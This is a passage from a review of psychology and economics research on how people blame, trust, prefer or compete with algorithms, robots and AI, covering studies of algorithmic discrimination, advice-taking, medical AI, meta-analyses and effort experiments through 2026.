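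The effect also appears among people who know more about the technology. In an experiment with more than 150 tech workers in Norway, those who said they knew more about AI were still less outraged by an algorithm's gender discrimination. In another experiment, people became more outraged when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexist practices had created the hiring algorithm. This supports the explanation based on motive, since people could more easily connect the algorithm's decisions with somebody's prejudice.

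Hidalgo and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in scenarios about hiring, admissions and promotion, although Hidalgo (2021) describes the difference as slight. Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in the conference poster *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, report the opposite about motive. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had taken the same discriminatory action. It is unclear why the results differ, but Bigman worked on both projects, so different teams using different methods can't be the whole reason. There is more evidence that people are less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination than that they always see less prejudice in it.

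If people are less outraged, an organisation is under less pressure to put things right. Suppose a company replaces a manager who turns down qualified women with a program that turns down the same women. The women are no better off, and the program may screen far more applicants than one manager could. Yet the public would be less angry. Bigman and colleagues found that people were also less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. They suggest that this could weaken collective action against systemic discrimination.

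People also reward improvements less when machines make them. A company's reputation improved less when its algorithms reduced gender inequality than when its employees did. Hidalgo and colleagues likewise found that people gave humans more credit than machines for correcting a biased decision. So if an organisation automates its hiring, public opinion of it may fall less when the system is biased and rise less when it is fair.

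People in these experiments still disapproved of what the biased algorithms did, so companies with such algorithms don't necessarily escape criticism. The experiment with the male programmers suggests that campaigners or journalists might counter muted outrage by finding out who built the system and what they knew. An organisation that wanted to limit the anger would have an incentive to present the decision as the work of a neutral program.

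### Perceived mind and blame

If machines provoke less outrage because they seem to have no motives, people should blame a machine more when it seems to have a mind. Joo tested this in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), which reports three studies using stories based on real incidents, such as photo software labelling Black people as gorillas and an algorithm prioritising high-status staff for COVID-19 vaccines.

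In Joo's correlational study, 180 people divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale was associated with almost 4 more percentage points of responsibility for the AI. In an experiment with 163 people, Joo gave some of the AIs a human identity. The vaccine algorithm, for example, became Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who has a dog and likes hiking, coffee and *Star Wars*. This raised perceived mind from 2.3 to 3.0 and ratings of the AI's fault by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. The description had no detectable effect on how much people liked or trusted the AI.

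A smaller experiment, with 101 people, gave weaker support. Participants assigned more responsibility to an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old when it was called Tony and liked playing the guitar, but the result was significant only on a one-sided test. Even with names and hobbies, the AIs in Joo's studies got less blame than the people and organisations around them. The studies also had no version in which a person did the same thing, so they show what makes people blame an AI more, but not whether they blame it more or less than they would blame a human.

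In the survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner, judgements about who deserved punishment correlated far more strongly with Agency than with Experience. It is also surprising that the perceived ability to feel predicted judgements of responsibility much better than the perceived ability to plan in Joo's first study. Perhaps the few people who credit an AI with feelings also think of it as a person in other ways.

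If designers make a machine seem to think and feel, people should be more willing to accept it as a decision-maker, according to Bigman and Gray's theory, but Joo's results suggest that they will also blame it more when things go wrong. Studies of robots' appearance have had mixed results. Malle and Scheutz added drawings to the coal mine story and found the difference between robot and human only when the robot looked mechanical. People judged a humanoid robot more like a man. But Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality of Their Decisions* describes a University of Helsinki study in which people thought less of moral decisions by humanoid robots than of the same decisions by a human or an ordinary-looking robot. Malle and Scheutz's humanoid design made the robot seem more like a person, while the Helsinki design may have made it seem like a disturbing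 imitation of one.

### Where the difference disappears

Some later experiments have found no general difference in how people judge humans and machines. *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* (Hedrih, 2023) describes three by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues with students in China. In the first, 195 students read about a human or an AI facing the standard trolley problem. They judged the AI's decision less moral and more blameworthy than the human's, whether or not it diverted the trolley. In Malle and colleagues' study, by contrast, judgements depended heavily on what the robot decided.

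Another 194 students read a version in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a footbridge in front of it. They disapproved of pushing strongly, and equally for a human and an AI. In the third experiment, 236 students judged both situations. Their average ratings of morality and wrongness were the same for humans and AI, although they still blamed the AI more for diverting the trolley. The researchers suggest that the footbridge provokes such a strong emotional reaction that people pay little attention to who does the pushing. The coal mine scenario produced a similar result when the lone miner's death became the means of stopping the train.

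These results are evidence against the idea that people are simply stricter with machines, but they don't invalidate the earlier findings, which answer different questions. People were very reluctant to let machines make life-and-death decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. They blamed robots slightly more than humans for failing to act, though this difference was sensitive to wording, and they judged machines less harshly than humans for discrimination. The review by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues found that people assign less responsibility to machines on average, but an average over cases like these would hide the reversals.

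Most people who rated these stories took part online. Swapping "repairman" for "robot" in the same text isolates the effect of the label, but what the word "robot" means to readers is less clear. Komatsu and colleagues showed participants six pictures of robots and asked which was closest to the one they had imagined. Choices varied, and about a tenth of the Americans had imagined no particular robot.

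Readers of a story are told facts that people would argue about in real life, such as that a tree fell or that an algorithm discriminated. After a real crash or rejection, someone has to establish what happened, which may be harder with a machine than with a person who can be questioned. We also can't tell from ratings of discrimination stories how many lawsuits or boycotts a company would avoid in practice.

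Hidalgo and colleagues defend their method by arguing that most people will encounter harmful robots in much the same way, through stories in the news and on social media. That is a fair point about public opinion, but it is less convincing for a jury, which spends days hearing about the people who designed, sold and operated the machine. The age of the data is also a problem. Joo collected responses in early 2022, before most people had talked to a language model, and the other main experiments are mostly older. If blame depends on how much mind a machine seems to have, people who now chat with language models every day may judge machines differently.

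## When people prefer the algorithm, from 2019

Machines in stories about harm usually act alone, but in daily life they more often give advice and a person decides how to use it. By the late 2010s, many researchers assumed that people would rather take such advice from another person. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of one of their experiments, with more accurate predictions improving the chance of winning $100. On average, the researchers expected participants to give an algorithm's advice 0.14 less weight than the same advice from people, but participants had given it about 0.12 more.

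### The same advice under two labels

In the experiment about romance, 286 participants read a description of a man or woman, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny that person would find the date and how much that person would enjoy a dinner together. In another experiment, 215 people forecast the chart positions of ten songs. As in the photograph task described earlier, the advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, and only its label differed. The researchers also repeated the photograph task with a single person as the human adviser.

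| Task | Participants | Human adviser | Weight of algorithm's advice | Weight of human advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a man's weight | 202 | Earlier participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast song rankings | 215 | 275 participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess a man's weight (repeat) | 102 | One participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The gap is much the same in every row, although predicting attraction seems a more human skill than guessing someone's weight.

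Some of this preference may reflect sensible guesses about what the algorithm knew. In the song and romance experiments, participants read only that "an algorithm" had produced the number, and they may have assumed it used sales figures or thousands of dating profiles. The first photograph experiment avoids this problem because participants knew that the algorithm had worked from earlier participants' estimates. They still gave it more weight than the plain average of those estimates. None of the human advisers was an expert, so we can't tell from these experiments whether people would prefer an algorithm to a doctor or a financial adviser.

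People can also prefer an algorithm and still use it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, and the algorithm's advice combined the estimates of 314. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. By the usual benchmark, one person's estimate should get a weight of about 0.5 and an average of 314 estimates nearly 1. Participants therefore underweighted the person's advice by 0.26 and the algorithm's by 0.66.

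### Experts and people's own judgement

The preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was people's own judgment. Logg and colleagues took the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments and asked 403 people whether an algorithm's estimate or a person's should determine their bonus. The algorithm was the choice of 88% of those offered another participant's estimate as the alternative, and 66% of those offered their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, but participants were more confident in themselves than in a stranger. This supports the suspicion that some apparent distrust of algorithms is really overconfidence.

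The other exception was a group of 70 US national security professionals, many of whom made forecasts for work. They and 301 members of the public guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the chances of three events, such as Britain triggering its departure from the EU by July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, so they were resisting advice in general more than algorithms in particular.

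Logg and colleagues say that this stubbornness made the professionals less accurate, and with the algorithm's advice they did do worse than the public. But three events are too few to settle who was right to listen. The paper scores forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a confident wrong one. The advice scored 0.08, 0.42 and 1.55 on the three events, and its average was

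(0.08 + 0.42 + 1.55) / 3 ≈ 0.68

Someone who answered "50%" every time would have scored 0.5. The advice did badly because it gave only a 12% chance to an event that happened two days before the deadline. The advice may well have been good but unlucky, yet its poor result makes the professionals' reluctance to follow it look less foolish.

### Why the 2015 experiments still stand

Participants in the 2019 experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Most people in the 2015 experiments also bet on the model if they had not seen it make a mistake, and Logg and colleagues got a similar result when they used that condition in their airline task.

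Whether this initial preference or the later loss of trust matters more in practice depends on whether people discover the mistakes. Someone who takes an algorithm's advice about a pension may not learn for decades whether it was good, and an employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. But a navigation app's mistakes are obvious within minutes. Seeing an error doesn't always end the preference, either. Logg and colleagues cite late-1990s experiments on logic problems in which people agreed more with an argument from an "expert system" than with the same argument from a human, even after they had seen the system err.

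### Facts and feelings

People start out favouring algorithms for some tasks and humans for others. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) proposed in *Let the Machine Decide* that this depends on how objective the task seems. People trust algorithms with tasks that involve measurable facts, such as data analysis or giving directions. They trust them less with tasks that seem to need intuition or feeling, because they think machines lack both.

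One of their six experiments used online advertisements, so it measured what people did rather than what they said. For financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked on an advertisement for a human adviser and 1.6% on one for an algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%. That roughly fourfold gap for dating advice is hard to dismiss, although a click is a very small commitment and advertising platforms may show different advertisements to different kinds of people.

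How objective a task seems also depends on its description. Castelo and colleagues asked people to forecast a stock index with an algorithm's help. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. The gap nearly disappeared among participants who had also read that algorithms can compose music and recognise emotions. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes a similar result on Facebook, where more people clicked on advertisements for algorithmic dating advice if the text claimed that quantifiable data is the best way to choose a partner.

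The dating result seems to conflict with the romance experiment, where people gave more weight to the algorithm. One possible reason is that Logg and colleagues asked for numbers from 1 to 100, which may have made attraction seem measurable. Another is that their participants were predicting a stranger's taste, whereas people who click on a dating advertisement are presumably thinking of their own love lives.

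### The fear of being treated as average

Research on medicine fits the idea that people resist machines mainly on their own behalf. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) summarise their studies from the previous year. People were less willing to use a health service when an AI provided it, and would pay more to switch from an AI to an equally good human than the other way round. The researchers attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will treat a patient as an average case and overlook what is special about them.

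Several of the studies tested whether people were still reluctant once the worry about uniqueness neglect was removed. The reluctance disappeared when the AI tailored its care to the individual, when a human doctor kept the final decision, and when participants were considering care for somebody else. These results support uniqueness neglect over a general dislike of medical machines as the explanation. However, the human doctor may have helped for other reasons, such as giving patients somebody to hold responsible.

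Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge identify another cause in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*. People find an algorithm's reasoning hard to understand, and they overestimate how well they understand a doctor's. Explaining the algorithm would address only the first of these problems.

Researchers then disputed how much this reluctance matters. In three of the 2019 studies, participants compared a human doctor with a second provider, either another human or a computer, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) pointed out in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* that whenever the computer was more accurate, its average rating was between 4.64 and 5.97, so participants on average preferred it. Longoni and colleagues, who had written that participants resisted medical AI even when it performed better,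 replied that they had never meant people always reject it. Their claim was that a given advantage in accuracy increases preference for a provider less when that provider is a machine than when it is human.

Both statements are true of the same data. Pezzo and Beckstead's reading is the useful one for a hospital trying to predict whether patients will accept a clearly superior system. Longoni and colleagues also had people choose among providers that differed in type, price and accuracy. Whether the provider was human mattered slightly more than accuracy, but accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%. With a wider range, accuracy would probably have mattered most.

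### When people prefer AI, according to 163 studies

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposed that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and that the task needs no attention to the individual. The studies covered 93 kinds of decision, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* adds that a group of coders rated each one on both conditions. Forecasting a product's sales met both. AI recommends films well, but that task failed the second condition because it needs attention to the individual.

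Where both conditions held, people preferred AI, with an average d of 0.27. Everywhere else they preferred humans, with an average of −0.50. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate averages for the four combinations after removing eight extreme results:

| | AI seems more capable | AI doesn't seem more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Task doesn't need personalisation | 0.27 | −0.47 |
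| Task needs personalisation | −0.43 | −0.36 |

The need for personalisation makes a large difference to people's preferences when the AI seems capable, but no clear difference when it doesn't. That makes sense, because people who already think a machine is worse at a job would avoid it anyway.

The framework is less of a discovery than it looks from these numbers. Saying that people prefer AI where they think it is better comes close to restating the preference. The coders were also judging how a kind of decision generally looks, and the original participants may have seen it differently. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who considers CV screening impersonal while the applicants find it very personal. Results varied widely within each group, too. Even in the group most favourable to AI, the supplement's estimates imply that a new study could easily find slight aversion.

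The finding about personalisation supports Longoni and colleagues' explanation, but the evidence for Castelo and colleagues' explanation is weaker. When 13 coders rated how analytical and how emotional each decision was, neither rating helped predict where people would prefer AI. Zehnle and colleagues' *Descriptive Statistics* likewise lists an average of −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, which is not a significant difference. A single rating per task may not capture how people see it, since Castelo and colleagues changed how objective a task seemed by rewriting a sentence or two.

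### Why the averages differ

Zehnle and colleagues' average of −0.21 looks much milder than −0.50. The main reason is that −0.50 leaves out the studies in which people preferred AI. Weighting the four groups in the table by their numbers of effects gives a rough overall average for Qin and colleagues' data:

(106 × 0.27 − 27 × 0.43 − 181 × 0.36 − 92 × 0.47) / 406 ≈ −0.23

The two projects therefore found almost the same overall reluctance, and then divided it up in different ways.

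Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found a slightly smaller average effect of −0.15 (95% confidence interval −0.22 to −0.08) across 287 effect sizes from studies with more than 119,000 people. This interval overlaps with Zehnle and colleagues' interval of −0.29 to −0.14, so the two averages are compatible. Li and colleagues included only papers from higher-ranked journals and conferences, and looked at acceptance of AI rather than every kind of reaction to it.

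The average effect is small and a poor guide to any particular case. By Zehnle and colleagues' figures, the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −1.20, a very strong preference for humans, to 0.78, a strong preference for AI. The AI's role is a better guide. People accept AI more readily when it has less control, and this is probably the most dependable result in the field. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average effect was −0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and −0.05 when its autonomy was limited. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was about a third of a standard deviation lower when the AI carried out decisions than when it only advised. The same pattern appears in the patients who accepted AI once a doctor had the last word, and in the 64 out of 100 people in Bigman and Gray's study who wanted a doctor to decide with a computer's advice.

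### Robots and study design

The syntheses seem to contradict each other about robots. Zehnle and colleagues report that people respond most negatively to AI with a body, with an average of −0.83 for robots, compared with −0.24 for algorithms, −0.22 for assistants and −0.17 for AI systems. Qin and colleagues, however, found that appreciation was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms.

The −0.83 figure comes from only 13 of the 440 effects, and a few unusual studies could have produced it. The two projects also drew on different literatures. Three quarters of Zehnle and colleagues' effects came from information systems, marketing and management, while Qin and colleagues included several papers on social robots and on robots in hotels and restaurants. Qin and colleagues' comparison was also specifically about appreciation. People might like a robot that does an impersonal job well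 and still dislike one that drives them around or makes decisions about their welfare.

In an article about the study by Zehnle and colleagues, the Spanish business school Esade partly attributes the dislike of robots to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something almost human. The study's data give this little support. Responses to AI with human-like features were less negative on average (−0.07) than responses to AI without them (−0.23), though the difference could be due to chance. Li and colleagues found lower acceptance of human-like AI after controlling for other features, but with only 18 such effects. Castelo and colleagues increased reliance on algorithms by describing them as having human-like abilities, which may work differently from a human-like face or voice.

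Researchers agree more about the effect of study design. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation of AI in studies where each participant met only a human or only an AI, and Zehnle and colleagues found stronger aversion to AI where participants met both. Direct comparison seems to bring out a preference for humans, although Li and colleagues found no effect of design in their data.

### Change over time

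If aversion to AI comes partly from unfamiliarity, it should fade as people get used to the technology. The following averages are from Zehnle and colleagues' data, grouped by year of publication. Cognitive responses are judgements about an AI, such as how competent it is, and affective responses are feelings about it.

| Published | All responses | Cognitive | Affective | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
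| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | – |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

People in the most recent studies judged AI to be about as competent as humans, but they still liked it less and were less inclined to use it. Li and colleagues also found that reluctance fell by about 0.02 a year, after they controlled for the kinds of AI and tasks in each study. At that pace, an average reluctance of 0.15 would take seven or eight years to disappear.

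The data can't support the Esade article's claim that resistance has declined steadily, "especially since 2022", when ChatGPT appeared. The latest papers in the collection came out in 2023, and researchers would have run many of their experiments before ChatGPT existed. Nearly all of the decline came between the last two periods, so it wasn't steady. Only 43 of the 440 effects date from before 2015, which makes the early averages unreliable. Researchers also changed what they studied over these two decades, and the table may partly reflect a move towards tasks that people don't mind giving to a machine.

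### Attitudes and reliance since language models

There are fewer experiments from the years since language models came into everyday use, but they don't suggest that people reject a good answer because a machine wrote it. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, notes that people may avoid an algorithm because they believe it is less able, or because they dislike choosing it whatever its ability, and separates the two. In a preregistered online experiment, participants rated answers to factual and opinion questions about economics, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm was the source. They did not systematically favour the human answers.

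People also preferred an AI's ethical advice to a human expert's in the 2026 study described earlier. This reverses the usual result with experts, although the evidence comes from a single pilot study.

One reason people might accept language models more readily than earlier systems is that the models are general-purpose. Li and colleagues found that, with other features held constant, people were more accepting of general-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT, than of AI built for one specialised job. Without those controls, the difference was small and not significant, so the advantage is uncertain.

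People can rate an algorithm's answer highly, or say they prefer its advice, without relying on it. In Logg and colleagues' airline experiment, people were on average far more confident in the algorithm than in themselves, yet a third of them bet their bonus on themselves. Li and colleagues found similar averages for attitudes (−0.12) and behaviour (−0.17), but after they accounted for other differences between the studies, behaviour was clearly less favourable to AI than attitudes were. Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation was stronger in what people said than in what they did. Zehnle and colleagues' studies of recorded behaviour show a slight difference in the other direction, but it is not significant.

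Li and colleagues also counted intentions to use AI as behaviour, and only 7 of their 287 effects came from real-world settings. But people may rely on AI more than they admit. In experiments published in 2026, Niszczota and Gruetzner found that people would pay to punish others for using a language model. This gives users a reason to hide their use, which makes surveys of attitudes a poor guide to how much people use these models.

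Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*, invite other researchers to add new effect sizes to their data, which should help bring the record up to date. Rerunning old experiments word for word would test for change more directly. For example, a new group could guess the weight of the man in the photograph, with the same advice under the same two labels. This would be inexpensive, and a change in the task could not explain any difference in the results.

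## Competing with machines and working beside them, from 2019

A machine that shares people's work or competes with them for a prize can affect what they earn, so it is harder to ignore than one that only gives advice. Since 2019, several experiments have measured how hard people try in these situations. In one of the earliest, people produced slightly less beside a machine coworker than beside a human one.

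### A robot on the assembly line

Corgnet and colleagues had 192 people at a US university work on a computerised assembly line. Each group of three copied coloured patterns onto a grid of 49 squares. The first worker filled in one colour, the second added another and the third finished the pattern. Each worker had 12 seconds. A correct square added one cent to earnings and a wrong one subtracted a cent. Workers completed 23 grids in each of five periods, and the computer drew new groups and positions before every period.

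Half the participants worked in groups of three in which one member was a program, described to them as a robot. The researchers set it to fill squares correctly, fill them wrongly or leave them blank as often as the average human worker did. Participants knew its position in the line and that it could make mistakes. Some groups received team pay, which gave each member a third of the group's total. Others received a piece rate, which paid people for their own output.

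The researchers expected a robot to weaken three social incentives. Altruistic people work harder when a coworker shares the proceeds. Envious people work harder to avoid earning less than a coworker. Workers also feel social pressure from the next worker in line, who sees what they did and may lose money because of it. The model assumes that people feel none of this towards a robot.

Which incentive matters depends on the pay. Under team pay, an extra cent of output gives everyone a third of a cent. Suppose someone values a human coworker's money at 0.3 of their own, a number invented for illustration. The extra cent is then worth

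with two human coworkers: 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.53

with one human and one robot: 1/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.43

Replacing one person with a robot removes about a fifth of this worker's incentive to make an effort. Envy plays no part under team pay because everyone in the group earns the same. Under a piece rate, nobody's effort affects anyone else's pay, so altruism and this kind of social pressure no longer matter, but envy can still motivate people.

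People in groups with a robot produced 8.3 cents less per period on average, around 2% of the roughly 370 cents that a worker who made no mistakes would have produced. The task may have hidden part of the effect, since it left little room for extra effort. People in a pilot study had performed almost perfectly, and the researchers had shortened each turn by a second to make the task harder.

The loss was 9.6 cents under team pay and 7.5 cents under the piece rate. Neither figure is significant on its own at the 5% threshold. *Peer effects in an automated world* (Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo, 2023), the published version of the study, says that people underperform with algorithms especially under team incentives. In the original data, however, the two losses differ by only 2 cents, with a margin of error of about 15 cents.

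### Altruism, envy and the next person in line

After the work, participants made several choices about dividing money with another person. The researchers used these choices to identify altruistic and envious workers.

| Pay | Type of worker | People | Change in output with a robot (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team pay | Altruistic | 43 | −15.8 |
| Team pay | Not altruistic | 51 | −6.0 |
| Piece rate | Envious | 41 | −18.6 |
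| Piece rate | Not envious | 55 | +0.2 |

The pattern matches the model, but the evidence for altruism is weaker than it looks, because the estimate for people who weren't altruistic is so imprecise that their true loss could have been as large as the altruists'. The contrast between envious and other workers is clearer, though only just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The envious workers seem to have competed against other people but not against the robot, which counts against de Melo and Gratch's claim that people envy machines.

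The largest effect concerned social pressure. Under team pay, people in the second position in groups with a robot produced 35 cents more when a human was next in line than when the robot was. Under the piece rate, the difference was 5 cents and not significant. Each person was second with the robot next in about one period out of six, so the gap under team pay would lower average output by about 6 cents, more than half of the total loss under that pay scheme.

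This comparison is flawed because each of these groups contained only one robot, so a second worker with a human behind them always had the robot in front, and vice versa. Some of the 35 cents could therefore come from whether people took over a grid from a human or the robot. Workers made few mistakes, so this probably isn't the whole explanation, but the estimate comes from only 68 observations.

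People reported the same levels of pleasure, arousal and control whether or not a robot was in the group, so the data don't show the hostility implied by the paper's phrase for the effect, "rage against the machine". People also weren't exploiting the robot, as they do with cooperative machines in some games, because working less cost them money under both pay schemes. The simplest reading is that other people make us work a little harder and a robot doesn't.

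### Teams with an AI member

A loss of 2% on a colouring task is small, but teams that have to coordinate may lose more. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) describes an experiment with 22 teams in which the supposed AI teammate was really a human expert. Teams with this teammate did worse overall than teams that knew they were all human, though there was no significant gap on easy tasks.

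There was no significant gap in the first session either. The human teams did better in the second and third, whether members could talk freely, use only command words or not communicate at all. So the problem may be less an initial prejudice than how well people learn to work with a teammate they think is a machine. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the difference between declared bots and humans also appeared only after the first round. But the team experiment didn't isolate the effect of the label, since an expert posing as an AI may behave differently from an ordinary human teammate.

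People may also do less because they hand work over. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) argues that delegating to an AI agent is socially easier than delegating to a colleague, which can strain the relationship. The paper also cites studies in which people reduced their effort when an AI's prediction was confident. This may be a sensible division of labour if the AI does the task well. On Corgnet and colleagues' assembly line, by contrast, nobody could delegate their squares, so any effort people withheld was lost.

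### Racing a robot arm

Studying people beside a robot that performs like an average person reveals little about how they work beside one that is much better or worse. *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, by Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues (2019), reported an experiment that varied the robot's speed. Sixty people, nearly all of them students, sat opposite a robot arm. Both counted the Gs in a string of 20 characters, then put a block in the matching bin, earning a point for each correct answer. Each person played ten two-minute rounds, and before each one a screen showed the robot's projected score, which ranged from 5 to 45. No human scored above 35.

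Each round offered a prize of between 10 cents and $3.80, and a lottery decided whether the person won it. The chance of winning was

p = (human score − robot score + 50) / 100

Someone who scored 20 against a robot that scored 10 had a 60% chance, while the same score against a robot that scored 40 gave a 30% chance. In both cases, one more correct answer would have added one percentage point, so a person who weighed only the expected money against the effort should have worked equally hard against a slow robot and a fast one.

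People worked slightly less hard against fast robots. Each extra point for the robot lowered the human score by 0.043 points on average, which amounts to a drop of 1.72 points, or 8.4% of the average human score, between the slowest robot and the fastest. Participants also rated their own ability lower after rounds against faster robots, even after the researchers accounted for their actual scores. The task itself never changed.

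The size of the prize had no detectable effect, which is a problem for any theory in which people work for money. A robotic voice announced the current chance of winning every five seconds, which may have distracted people from the amount. They may also have cared about winning itself. Few seem to have thought of the arm as a rival with a mind, and one participant called it "just a counter going up at a steady rate".

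### Why a strong opponent might discourage people

The researchers attribute this to disappointment aversion, the tendency to mind falling short of expectations more than one enjoys exceeding them by the same amount. Someone with little chance of winning expects little, so losing hardly hurts. Working harder raises the chance of winning, but it also raises hopes, so a loss hurts more.

Write v for the value of the prize and λ for how much more a disappointment weighs than a pleasant surprise of the same size. Leaving out the cost of effort, the value of a chance p is

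pv + p(1 − p)v − λp(1 − p)v

The first term is the expected prize, the second is the pleasure of a win that wasn't certain, and the third is the pain of a loss. If λ is 2, the whole expression reduces to p²v. For a $2 prize, one more correct answer is then worth

from 60% to 61%: (0.61² − 0.60²) × $2 ≈ 2.4 cents

from 30% to 31%: (0.31² − 0.30²) × $2 ≈ 1.2 cents

The same answer is worth half as much against the fast robot, although it adds the same expected money, 2 cents, in both cases.

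This theory makes an unusual prediction. If a better robot raised the person's chance of winning, people should work harder beside a fast robot. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023), in *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments*, tested this with 60 more students and a new formula:

p = (human score + robot score) / 100

The discouragement disappeared. Each extra robot point was now associated with a rise of 0.023 points in the human score, which wasn't significantly different from zero. The difference between the two experiments, 0.066 points, was significant. The evidence therefore supports the claim that helpful robots don't discourage people, but doesn't yet show that they encourage them.

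The new result also counts against the simpler explanation that people treat the robot's score as a target and give up when it looks out of reach. A score of 45 was just as far out of reach when it helped them. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two formulas. They ran the experiments about nine months apart and rewarded participants for turning up with $10 in the first and course credit in the second. Students who came for credit may have had other reasons to work hard. Depending on who classified the answers, 21 to 25 of them said they always did their best when asked how they chose their effort, compared with 8 to 12 in the first experiment.

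The formula also affected how people felt about the robot. They liked a fast robot less when it reduced their chances and more when it improved them, though they thought it equally competent either way. The robot damaged their confidence in their own ability about three times as much when it competed with them. An employer who ranks staff against a machine might get less work and lower morale than one who shares the gains from the same machine, but the effects on effort were too small to be sure of this.

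Neither experiment included a human rival, so they can't show that strong machines are more discouraging than strong people. The nearest evidence is a 2012 experiment by David Gill and Victoria Prowse, whose design both studies adapted and whose prize formula the first one reused. In that experiment, one person worked after seeing another person's score, and each extra point in the score they saw lowered their own by about 0.045 points. The tasks differed and that estimate isn't quite statistically significant, but it is almost identical to the 0.043 for the robot. The theory would predict this similarity, because disappointment doesn't depend on who the opponent is.

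### The auction experiment of 2026

The students facing the robot arm could see exactly how well it would perform. Ferraz and Houf tested whether a description of the opponent is enough to change how people compete. In February and March 2026, they recruited 1,395 people in the UK to play a two-player online auction against either another participant or one of two AI agents. As described earlier, every description was true, and the design separated the effect of the label from the effect of the opponent.

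The prize in each round was 100 points, worth 20p. Either player could raise the bid at any moment, in steps of 5. Only the player who was behind could concede, and the round also ended if that player did nothing for ten seconds. Each player then paid their own last bid, but only the higher bidder got the prize.

This rule creates a trap. Suppose you have bid 95 and your rival has bid 100. If you concede, you lose 95 points. If you bid 105 and win, you lose only 5, so it is tempting to go on although the price now exceeds the prize. The risk is that your rival raises again and you then give up, having lost 105. If q is the chance that your rival concedes, bidding once more breaks even when

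q × (−5) + (1 − q) × (−105) = −95

which gives q = 0.10. Any better chance than one in ten makes another bid worthwhile. But your rival then faces the same choice at a higher price, and can reason the same way.

Both players would do best by taking turns to win at a very low price. Few human pairs managed this, and in only 15% of them did both players finish the 30 rounds with a positive balance. The typical pair's average closing price was 50 points. At that price, the two players could together pay up to 95 points for a prize of 100. In one pair out of seven, the average price exceeded the value of the prize.

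Participants with a negative balance received no bonus but didn't have to pay anything. Someone with a large negative balance could therefore keep bidding at little personal risk, which may have inflated the most extreme prices. The rule was the same under every description, so it doesn't obviously bias the comparison between them.

### What the descriptions changed

The median price was about 56 points among participants who faced a human but had read only that they faced "an opponent". The table shows how naming a possible opponent changed the median price when the actual opponent stayed the same.

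| Possible opponent named in the description | Change in median price (% of the prize) |
|---|---|
| A human | +6.7 |
| An AI trained to imitate humans | +0.3 |
| An AI | −3.2 |
| An AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 |

Only the first and last effects are distinguishable from zero, and the 15.5-point gap between them is the strongest result in the experiment. Ferraz and Houf conclude that the content of a description matters, rather than the distinction between humans and machines as such. The evidence that the distinction itself doesn't matter is weaker. The estimate for the plain "AI" label is compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 3, and it is almost 10 points below the estimate for the human label, so a plain AI label may well make people bid less than a human label does.

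People often raised their own bid when they were already winning, which added to what they would have to pay, and the descriptions seem to have affected this habit in particular. These raises made up about half of what a typical participant added to the price. The human label increased them by 0.6 per round, and the "optimal" label reduced them by 0.7. Neither label detectably changed how often people answered a rival's bid. Perhaps people push ahead to intimidate a human but see no point in trying to intimidate a machine that plays optimally. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the finding needs a separate test.

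Lower bids in this auction aren't equivalent to lower effort on the assembly line, because a bidder who stops raising early can save money, while a worker who copies fewer squares earns less. If the "optimal" label discouraged people from raising their bids, those raises may have been foolish. But the label didn't help pairs reach a truce, since the chance that both players finished ahead was 4.6 percentage points lower with it.

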